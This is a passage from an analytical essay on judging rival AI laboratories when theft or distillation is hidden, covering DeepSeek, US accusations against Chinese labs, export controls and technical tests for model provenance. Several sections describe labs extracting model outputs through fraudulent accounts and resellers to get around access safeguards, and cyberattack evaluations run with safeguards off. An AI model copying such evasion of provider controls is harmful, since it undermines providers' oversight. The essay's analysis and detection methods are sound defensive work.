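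In the story, a monitoring system alerts the victim to the theft, but the plot didn't require that. If the system had missed the theft, American officials would have seen only a Chinese model that was suddenly almost as good as their own. They might then have looked for a secret data center, or concluded that export controls had failed, while the spies kept their access. Comparing the two versions would be an easy exercise, but it would show what the writers expect officials to do, which may differ from what officials would do.

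### An experiment with a hidden theft

None of these studies asked participants to judge a jump while hiding from them that it came from theft. An experiment could do so by giving analysts a file on an invented laboratory, with three years of test scores, rough figures for its staff and chips, and then a jump. The analysts would estimate how good its researchers are, forecast its position a year later and judge whether its government is hostile. Every group would get the same file with one difference:

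| Group | Extra information | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Shows what analysts assume by themselves |
| 2 | A list of possible causes that includes theft | Shows how much a reminder helps |
| 3 | Proof that the laboratory stole the model | Shows judgments when the theft is known |
| 4 | Proof that the laboratory trained the model itself | Shows judgments when the work is known to be its own |

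Groups 1 and 3 could differ even if everyone reasoned well, because an analyst who doesn't know of a theft will sometimes be wrong even after weighing the evidence perfectly. To account for this, the researchers could tell everyone how often laboratories in the imagined world steal, and how often each kind of laboratory makes a jump. With the rates in the earlier example, where one laboratory in ten has stolen a model, the correct probability that the rival is exceptional is 45%. An answer near 79% would suggest that the analyst had ignored the possibility of theft. If group 2's answers fell well below 45%, the reminder would have made its members too suspicious.

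Afterward, the researchers could tell group 1 about the theft and ask the same questions again. If its answers stayed higher than group 3's, the analysts' first impression would have persisted even after they learned of the theft. This would matter to governments, which may learn of a theft only after basing policy on the wrong explanation.

Such an experiment would need about 260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 51% and 63% at the usual level of statistical significance. Recruiting that many people is easy in a survey of the public but very hard among intelligence analysts. Getting enough results from war games is even harder, because a whole game counts as one result. With 20 games in each of two groups, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 50% against nearly 90%.

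The participants would also know that nothing was at stake. This may matter less than it seems, since Brutger and colleagues found in 2023 that telling people a scenario was hypothetical did not substantively change the results of survey experiments. But they also found that adding background detail weakened the effects. Real analysts read many reports, so an experiment that describes a jump only briefly might exaggerate how much one fact, such as news of a theft, would change an analyst's mind.

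## How the progress of Chinese AI laboratories was explained, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had launched a few months earlier, and anyone could download R1's weights. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors thought AI companies might need fewer of its chips. Americans offered three explanations for R1: DeepSeek's engineers were unusually efficient, the company had more chips than it admitted, or it had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models.

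American companies and agencies accused several Chinese developers of large-scale copying through distillation, but most of the details came out a year or more after R1. Observers therefore had to explain Chinese progress while much of the alleged copying was hidden, as they would after a theft. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese laboratory stole an American model's weights.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

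The famous $5.6 million cost figure was for V3, the model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and used as the base for R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 bases the figure on about 2.8 million hours of use of Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The figure covers only the final training of V3. The report says that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips.

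Many people compared this number with everything American companies spent on AI, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. A fair comparison, with the cost of training a single American model, left much less to explain. In an essay that January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs.

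### Engineers, chips or copied answers

DeepSeek had published many of its methods, so outsiders could check whether they saved money. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation. To train R1, DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones. Other researchers soon used similar methods to improve the reasoning of smaller models.

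Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought that only about 10,000 were H100s and that the rest were types Nvidia had designed for China. It estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

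These estimates do not contradict the cost figure for V3. DeepSeek said it trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips. With 50,000 chips, the same work would have taken little more than two days. A laboratory with that many chips would have used most of them for experiments and for answering users. Its final training could still have been cheap, but the research before it would have been expensive.

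OpenAI said in late January that it had evidence of distillation, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial," but neither published it. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated.

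The House select committee on China combined two of the explanations in April 2025, saying that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, including restricted ones, and that it was "highly likely" that the company had unlawfully distilled American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee relied on outside estimates for its claims about the chips, so its report did not independently confirm them.

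DeepSeek gave its own account in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. It said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips, and acknowledged for the first time that it also owned older A100 chips, which it had used for preparatory work. It denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but said that V3 might have learned from those models indirectly, because the web pages in its training data included many answers they had written.

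One of the paper's reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be certain DeepSeek was telling the truth, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method was probably good enough without OpenAI's data. By the end of 2025, the evidence for DeepSeek's engineering was stronger than the evidence on its chips and on distillation, because outsiders could test the engineering, while the other evidence came mostly from people who had not published their sources.

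### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of further distillation. Mahmood, a witness at a committee hearing in April, quoted OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for taking American capabilities. He added that the Chinese companies used these pipelines to build near-frontier models without costly innovation.

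Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, that three Chinese laboratories had held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

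The laboratories wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek's accounts asked it to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, and to grade other answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. They also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and Chinese leaders. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its next model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

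Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses and account data. It said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, wrote to federal agencies. He alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, Axios reports in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander," according to PC Gamer. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected distillation, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown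 and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad.

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models so far. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. A week after the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

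The NSA, CISA and FBI gave the fullest official account in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that, according to the agencies, Z.AI had taken billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

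The advisory is evidence of how DeepSeek worked in 2025, but it explains little about why R1 was so good. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1, including GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year. The list also omits o1, the model that people in January 2025 suspected DeepSeek of copying.

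The claim about Kimi K3 has a similar problem. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic published its documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Developers spend months on the early training of a model that large, so data from Fable 5 could probably have affected only the last stage, when developers improve the model's answers and teach it particular skills. This stage can make a big difference, but Moonshot must have built most of K3 without Fable 5. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, and the agencies say it did.

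### China's reply

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It also said that distillation was a neutral technique, common throughout the industry, and that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength," according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

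The commerce ministry argued that distillation is normal. It would not have needed this argument if Chinese companies had not distilled American models, but the argument is not an admission. Chinese officials took a softer line in private when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where distillation was intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An American official gave this account in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

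The ministry was right that the technique itself is ordinary. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that academics often distill other companies' models for research. American developers have also copied rivals. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

The state-run Chinese press complained that the American agencies had offered no proof (Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies had listed models and dates, which earlier accusers had not done, but had given little that an outsider could verify. Their advisory and Anthropic's announcement may not be independent of each other, since the agencies could have got much of their information from the companies.

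Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, many of which describe using American models' answers as training material. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to improve one of Alibaba's models. These documents show that the practice was widespread and often open, but they do not confirm the use of fraudulent accounts.

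### How much progress could the exchanges explain?

Anthropic said the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities they had extracted, but did not say how large that part was. The number of exchanges gives only a rough idea. The table shows how much text the laboratories could have collected, assuming each exchange produced 2,000 tokens or, for long programming tasks, 20,000.

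| Laboratory | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Share of total | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1% | 0.3 billion | 3 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 21% | 6.8 billion | 68 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 79% | 26 billion | 260 billion |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns language and general knowledge from text. Even the highest figure for MiniMax is less than 2% of that, so answers from Claude could not have replaced the text used in this stage.

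Exchanges with Claude could have mattered much more in the last stage of training, which uses far less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. MiniMax had 13 million exchanges with Claude, 16 times that number, while DeepSeek had fewer than a fifth of 800,000. If these counts are roughly complete, distillation from Claude could have shaped MiniMax's models a great deal and DeepSeek's only a little. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and the laboratories also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

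A small number of good examples can greatly improve a model. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained one of Alibaba's models on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning taken from a Google model. It then solved about half the problems on a hard mathematics test, up from about a quarter. Since 1,000 examples are too few to teach that much mathematics, Alibaba's model must already have learned most of it, and training on the copied reasoning taught the model how to use it.

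The exchanges also differed in value. When DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, it needed only a short reply each time, but thousands of these grades could steer a model's training. Many other requests may have produced nothing useful. To measure the gain properly, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without the American data and compare the two. The Chinese laboratories could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

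An observer may learn more from what happens when the copying stops. The American agencies advised companies to give suspected distillers altered answers or quietly send their requests to weaker models. If this works and distillation was the main source of Chinese progress, the Chinese laboratories should soon slow down. But the United States was tightening its chip controls at the same time, so a slowdown in 2027 could come from either the loss of distillation or the lack of chips. It announced further restrictions in November, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense package (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

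### Did hidden copying make export controls look useless?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, partly to keep Chinese laboratories behind. When those laboratories nearly caught up, many people concluded that the controls had failed or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that observers made this mistake because they could not see the laboratories' copying through distillation, and so "incorrectly" took Chinese progress as evidence that innovation could get around the controls.

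This real policy dispute is an example of the misjudgement of competence described at the start. Anthropic's reasoning is sound up to a point, but finding a hidden cause of Chinese progress doesn't make that progress evidence that the controls work.

Suppose an official is 60% sure that the controls are holding back China's indigenous capability. The official thinks a Chinese laboratory has a 10% chance of nearly catching up if the controls are working and a 50% chance if they aren't. When a laboratory does nearly catch up, the official's confidence in the controls should fall to 23%. If the official then learns that the laboratory distilled American models on a large scale, and thinks this raised its chances to 40% if the controls are working and 60% if they aren't, confidence should recover only to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the official would end up more confident than at the start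 only if a laboratory that distilled American models were more likely to catch up when the controls were working than when they weren't.

Statements by Chinese executives are better evidence that the controls matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites several executives who feared that the chip shortage would make China fall further behind. The executives may have wanted sympathy or looser rules, but they were also admitting a weakness to investors and customers.

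Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthens the case for controls because a laboratory needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This argument seems weaker, because American companies' chips produce the answers and the Chinese laboratory only has to train on them. If MiniMax collected 260 billion tokens, training a model like V3 on them would take less than 2% of the computing power needed for V3's first stage of training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be reused many times. Anthropic's argument fits reinforcement learning better, since a laboratory that takes problems from Claude still needs its own chips for its model to attempt them repeatedly.

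Even if the chip controls limit what Chinese laboratories can build alone, they may not keep Chinese products far behind, because a laboratory that can buy answers from the best American model does not need to match the research behind it. Officials who want to preserve an American lead would then need to restrict access to the models as well as the chips, which Anthropic also recommends.

Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and has long campaigned for export controls. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei said he was taking no position on reports of distillation and would take DeepSeek at its word about how it trained its models. He attributed V3 to falling costs and good engineering, and concluded that the United States needed strong export controls. A year later Anthropic gave distillation much more weight and reached the same conclusion.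 Both arguments could be correct, but the company's policy did not depend on which explanation was right.

Smuggled or hidden chips remain a possible explanation too. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that Chinese laboratories stayed close through talent, loopholes in the export rules and distillation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was one of Nvidia's large customers, helped supply restricted chips to China. If such chips reached the leading laboratories in large numbers, the observers who suspected undeclared hardware in 2025 were partly right.

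### The evidence of original work

Fudan University's paper, published in May 2026, makes the Chinese case in the most detail. It argues that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot supply a new design or make a model cheap to run. Its examples of original work are DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention*, which reduces the memory a model needs to track a long text, and its sparse attention, which lets a model read only the most relevant parts. Distillers could not have copied these methods from Claude's or GPT's answers, because the answers don't reveal how the models work internally.

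The paper also credits DeepSeek with the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. DeepSeek improved that design, but Google researchers had used it in large language models years earlier. The paper also cites the popularity of Chinese models as evidence of their originality, but customers who choose a cheap and capable model may not care where its abilities came from.

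A better example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere launched in March 2026. Anysphere promoted it as a frontier-level model it had trained itself, until developers found an identifier in its responses that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A founder then admitted that Composer 2 had started from Kimi. An Anysphere employee said that about a quarter of Composer 2's computing power had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into the company's own training. Moonshot publishes its weights, so this was not theft, but outsiders who judged Anysphere by its model alone would at first have given it too much credit.

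Other American companies use Chinese models too. The November report by the House's homeland security and China committees found that the models had become widespread in the American economy, partly because of their price. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says the committees' chairmen wanted to ban them from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen treated the models as good enough to create dependence on China, while alleging that some developers had sped up their progress by copying.

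People close to the two governments and the companies still disagree about how much the copying mattered. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave Chinese developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

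The six companies' published designs and the scale of their own training show substantial domestic capability, so on the public evidence the strongest American claim, that distillation was the core of all their work, goes too far. It would be just as hard to defend the claim that Chinese laboratories advanced through self-reliance alone. The share of progress due to distillation probably differs a lot between companies, and was perhaps smallest at DeepSeek, whose success started the argument.

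### How far behind are the Chinese laboratories?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. In May, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months" and noted that such estimates are uncertain.

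The average gap does little to show whether Chinese laboratories were learning from American models. An observer would expect laboratories that were doing so to trail by several months, because they have to wait for a new model, collect its answers and train on them. But a laboratory that did all its own work with fewer chips could also trail by seven months.

The gap also depends on the skill. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested its ability to attack computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

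| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Found a way to run any chosen code on the target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed the network attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 still did better than earlier open-weight models. On the benchmark that includes the 41 tasks and allows partial credit, it scored 32%, while the best of those earlier models scored 24%. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have used weaker versions.

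A distiller, like any other customer, can't learn from answers that the American model refuses to give. If distillation contributed much to Kimi K3, the model should therefore lag further behind American models in hacking than in ordinary programming. The test results fit this, but Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking. An observer could compare the two countries' models across many subjects, both those the American companies block and those they allow, to look for a clearer pattern.

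### What officials thought China intended

American officials had a low opinion of Chinese ability but feared Chinese progress. On the day the agencies published their advisory, Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." CISA's acting director warned at the same time that the campaigns threatened to close the gap. These statements are compatible, since a copier can catch up without being able to take the lead. But Bessent's claim holds only if Chinese laboratories do nothing except copy, and an official who believed it might overlook the next original Chinese method. Officials had responded to the Cox report with similar contempt and alarm.

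Officials gave little direct evidence of Beijing's plans. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," which does not mean the government had ordered them to. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encouraged distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories but did not tell companies to distill American models. In 2026 some developers asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of their answers. Companies carrying out a state plan would probably not have needed to ask, although by then they may have wanted official cover.

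MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude looks like an attempt to keep its product competitive. An observer can therefore explain the campaigns without assuming a military purpose. The switch doesn't rule one out, though, because a government preparing for conflict might want the same model.

The more alarming American interpretations often concerned what China could do with the models. In the June before the first disclosures, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, for uses such as coordinating drones. Just Security published an argument that the American government should act mainly to keep extracted capabilities out of Chinese military systems. On this view,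 it matters little why MiniMax or Moonshot copied Claude, because the army could use their models either way.

Mahmood went further and told the House committee that such methods were "inherently escalatory" and would, at their most extreme, involve substantial help from China's security services. That was a prediction about where distillation might lead, and an analyst who used it as evidence of current Chinese intentions would be assuming the worst.

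Chinese observers were also alarmed. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. Anthropic quoted the remark to show how far ahead the United States was. The remark also shows why a Chinese laboratory or official might think copying was necessary for defense, although the analyst wrote it after the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed.

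By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI while preparing measures against each other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published after President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, describes new American chip restrictions as a test of their fragile détente.

### Why proof of distillation is different from proof of stolen weights

Because a laboratory needs some capability of its own to distill a model, proof of distillation should lower an observer's opinion of a rival's engineers less than proof that they stole weights. In the earlier example, the observer thought there was a 20% chance that the rival was exceptional. If the rival's progress then jumped, proof that it had stolen the weights would return the estimate to 20%, because a stolen model would have helped an ordinary rival just as much. Suppose instead that the observer learns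 the rival distilled, and that distillation gives an exceptional laboratory a 0.60 chance of a jump and an ordinary one only 0.10. The probability that the rival is exceptional is then 60%.

Distillation leaves millions of requests in the victim's logs, but a careful intruder who steals weights may leave no trace. In that case, only technical tests on the rival's model might reveal the copying. This probably partly explains why companies reported so much distillation in 2026 and no stolen weights. It also means that the public record can't show which contributed more to Chinese progress.

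Known distillation could make a theft harder to notice. Once observers believe that distillation explains why a rival's model resembles an American one, they have less reason to look for another cause. A laboratory that had secretly stolen the weights might prefer to be accused of distillation, which is common, legally uncertain and much less serious. No public evidence suggests that any of the six companies stole weights. But an analyst who failed to consider distillation in 2025 could make the same mistake about stolen weights in 2026.

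## Technical tests for telling a copied model from an independent one

An observer who suspects that a rival's new model is a copy can sometimes check, depending on what the rival lets outsiders see. Published weights allow the best tests, because the observer can compare them directly with those of the suspected original. If the rival only sells access, the observer can still study the model's answers. If the rival offers neither, the observer has to rely on what it knows about the rival's chips, electricity, staff and earlier models.

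### Comparing weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. Two developers who use the same design and training text but different random numbers end up with different weights. A copied model keeps traces of the original's starting point, even after a lot of further training.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this fact to test whether two models are unrelated. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, whose order is arbitrary. The basic test has four steps:

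1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how closely each unit in one resembles each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total resemblance is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairs keep the original order, with the first unit in one model matching the first in the other, and so on. Copies mostly keep it, while in unrelated models the pairs fall in random order.
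4. Repeat this for every layer and combine the results into a *p-value*, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had p-values close to zero. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for the original. To check for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same text from different random numbers. The 16 p-values they report for this pair range from 0.027 to 0.93, about as expected for unrelated models.

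The basic test assumes that the two models have the same design and that nobody has disguised the copy. A second version drops both assumptions but has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, though it behaved correctly on the 141 unrelated pairs. Both versions treat a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, because the student has its own random starting point. An observer can therefore use them to tell stolen weights from distillation.

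Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025) compares the tables in which two models store a list of numbers for each token. The method finds the rotation that best aligns one table with the other, then calculates the probability that a random rotation would be as close to a simple reordering of the columns. On a public benchmark, it separated related from unrelated models without error. It still recognized a small Qwen model after Zhang had replaced the model's vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion more tokens. The method found no significant relation between DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

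Some of Zhang's p-values are smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This rules out chance but does not prove theft, because two small models that Zhang started from the same random numbers also matched. A match shows only that the models have a common origin, not which came first, so an investigator also needs dates and other evidence.

Other weight tests vary in quality. *SELF* (2025) reports that its test recognized models with parts removed and one that combined several others. But *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that some measures mostly detect similar training text rather than common ancestry. A shared vocabulary can also make models look alike. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that it accounted for more than a quarter of the measured similarity among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The paper corrected for this and tested its method on five models that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' models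 on R1's answers. The method ranked the true base model first for only one of the five, but in the top two for all of them.

These tests require both sets of weights. The most valuable American models are closed, so only their owners can compare them with a suspect model. A company that finds no match has ruled out only the copying of its own models.

### Did Huawei build Pangu from Qwen?

A dispute in July 2025 involved a simpler weight test. On 30 June Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters that it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group claimed that Huawei had derived Pangu from Qwen-2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It suspected *upcycling*, in which a developer uses a smaller model's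 weights to start a larger one and then trains the larger one further.

Their test used the four matrices in each layer that control *attention*, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which gave four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and measured how closely the two models' curves correlated. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they showed that the curves had also stayed similar in a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled.

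Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models." Zhang (2025) reports in the technology outlet TMTPost that the accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the usual standards. That could explain the notice, because a developer can reuse another company's software and still train its own weights.

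HonestAGI was an imperfect accuser. It was anonymous, its paper gave Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and its analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes. But both models' weights were public, so anyone could repeat the measurement.

The more serious problem is that a high correlation may not mean a model was copied. The test reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number. Each curve then has only a few dozen points, and neighboring layers often have similar values, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated ones would score above 0.9. In *LLM Fingerprint*, a reply to critics, HonestAGI conceded that one or two overlaps could be coincidence but said that Pangu and Qwen matched in too many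 parts. However, those matches are not independent evidence if similar designs and training settings could have produced all of them.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later examined the same measure on more than 110 pairs of models. The measure gave high scores to models built on a common base, as HonestAGI had claimed, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. The high score for Pangu and Qwen is therefore some evidence of a common base, but not proof. Zhang, whose matrix method makes a much finer comparison, listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin."

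Alibaba had published Qwen for others to use, so Huawei was accused of misrepresenting its work, not of stealing secret weights. If the accusation was true, observers who took Huawei at its word gave its engineers too much credit for the model, but they were not necessarily wrong about its chips. Even by HonestAGI's account, Huawei had trained the model on trillions of further tokens, so the Ascend chips could apparently handle a very large training job.

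### Testing the answers

When the rival keeps its weights secret but sells access, a tester can compare what the two models write. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measure how similar the suspect's answers are to those of the possible source, then test whether the similarity is significantly greater than that between unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the models they flagged were derived from the source, and they found 80–90% of the derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on frontier models.

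If copies were rare, a larger share of such a test's accusations would be false. If the test caught 85% of copies and wrongly flagged 1% of independent models, then among a hundred models with one copy, it would on average flag about one independent model for each copy it caught. The test would be more useful against a rival the observer already had reason to suspect. In the earlier example, where a jump made theft 57% likely, a positive result would raise that to 99% and a negative one would lower it to about 17%.

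Some methods need help from the owner of the original model. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that the tester can see the probability the original model assigns to each possible next token, but only the text that the suspect model returns. A company could do this when testing a rival's product, but a government analyst usually could not without the company's cooperation.

A tester can also use *fingerprint prompts*, which are chosen because the original model responds to them in an unusual way. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), the fingerprint is the model's pattern of choices between pairs of tokens, and a few hundred prompts are enough to check a suspected copy. An owner can also plant a fingerprint in the model's weights in advance. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) did this in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of the fingerprint survived further training on three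 sets of instructions, and at least 96% survived when the weights were stored at lower precision to save memory.

Shared mistakes can be stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. In 2024 the developers of the Chinese model MiniCPM suspected that an American student project, Llama3-V, had copied it. Zhang recounts that they exposed the copy using rare ancient inscriptions that they had trained their own model to read. They said that Llama3-V could also read the inscriptions and made the same errors, and two of its authors apologized. Mistakes that are common online would have been weaker evidence, because two models can learn them from the same web pages.

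### Detecting distillation

Output tests can also detect distillation. A model's owner can add a *watermark*, a slight preference for certain words that depends on a secret key, and a student model trained on enough of its answers will pick it up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 1,200 distilled models of 24 designs. Its method detected 45% of them, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method, at a threshold that would wrongly flag one innocent model in a thousand. In another experiment, with one student design and four teachers, it detected 96 to 100%, but at a threshold that would wrongly flag one in twenty. A government considering sanctions would need the stricter threshold and so would probably miss many cases.

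*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves on ordinary watermarks by choosing the words that will be easiest to detect in a student model later. The method gave stronger evidence of copying in mathematics, conversation and programming, with little loss in answer quality. It worked even when the researchers did not know the student's design.

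Without a watermark, the tester must judge which teacher the student most resembles. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the same model before distillation, which a secretive rival is unlikely to provide. It also warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another, so a clean comparison would be hard to find. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), which deals with image models, picks the teacher with the highest score from a list. It will pick a teacher even if the true one isn't on the list.

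A model running on stolen weights would also write like the original, so similar answers alone do not show whether the rival distilled the model or stole its weights.

### Accounting for chips, power and earlier models

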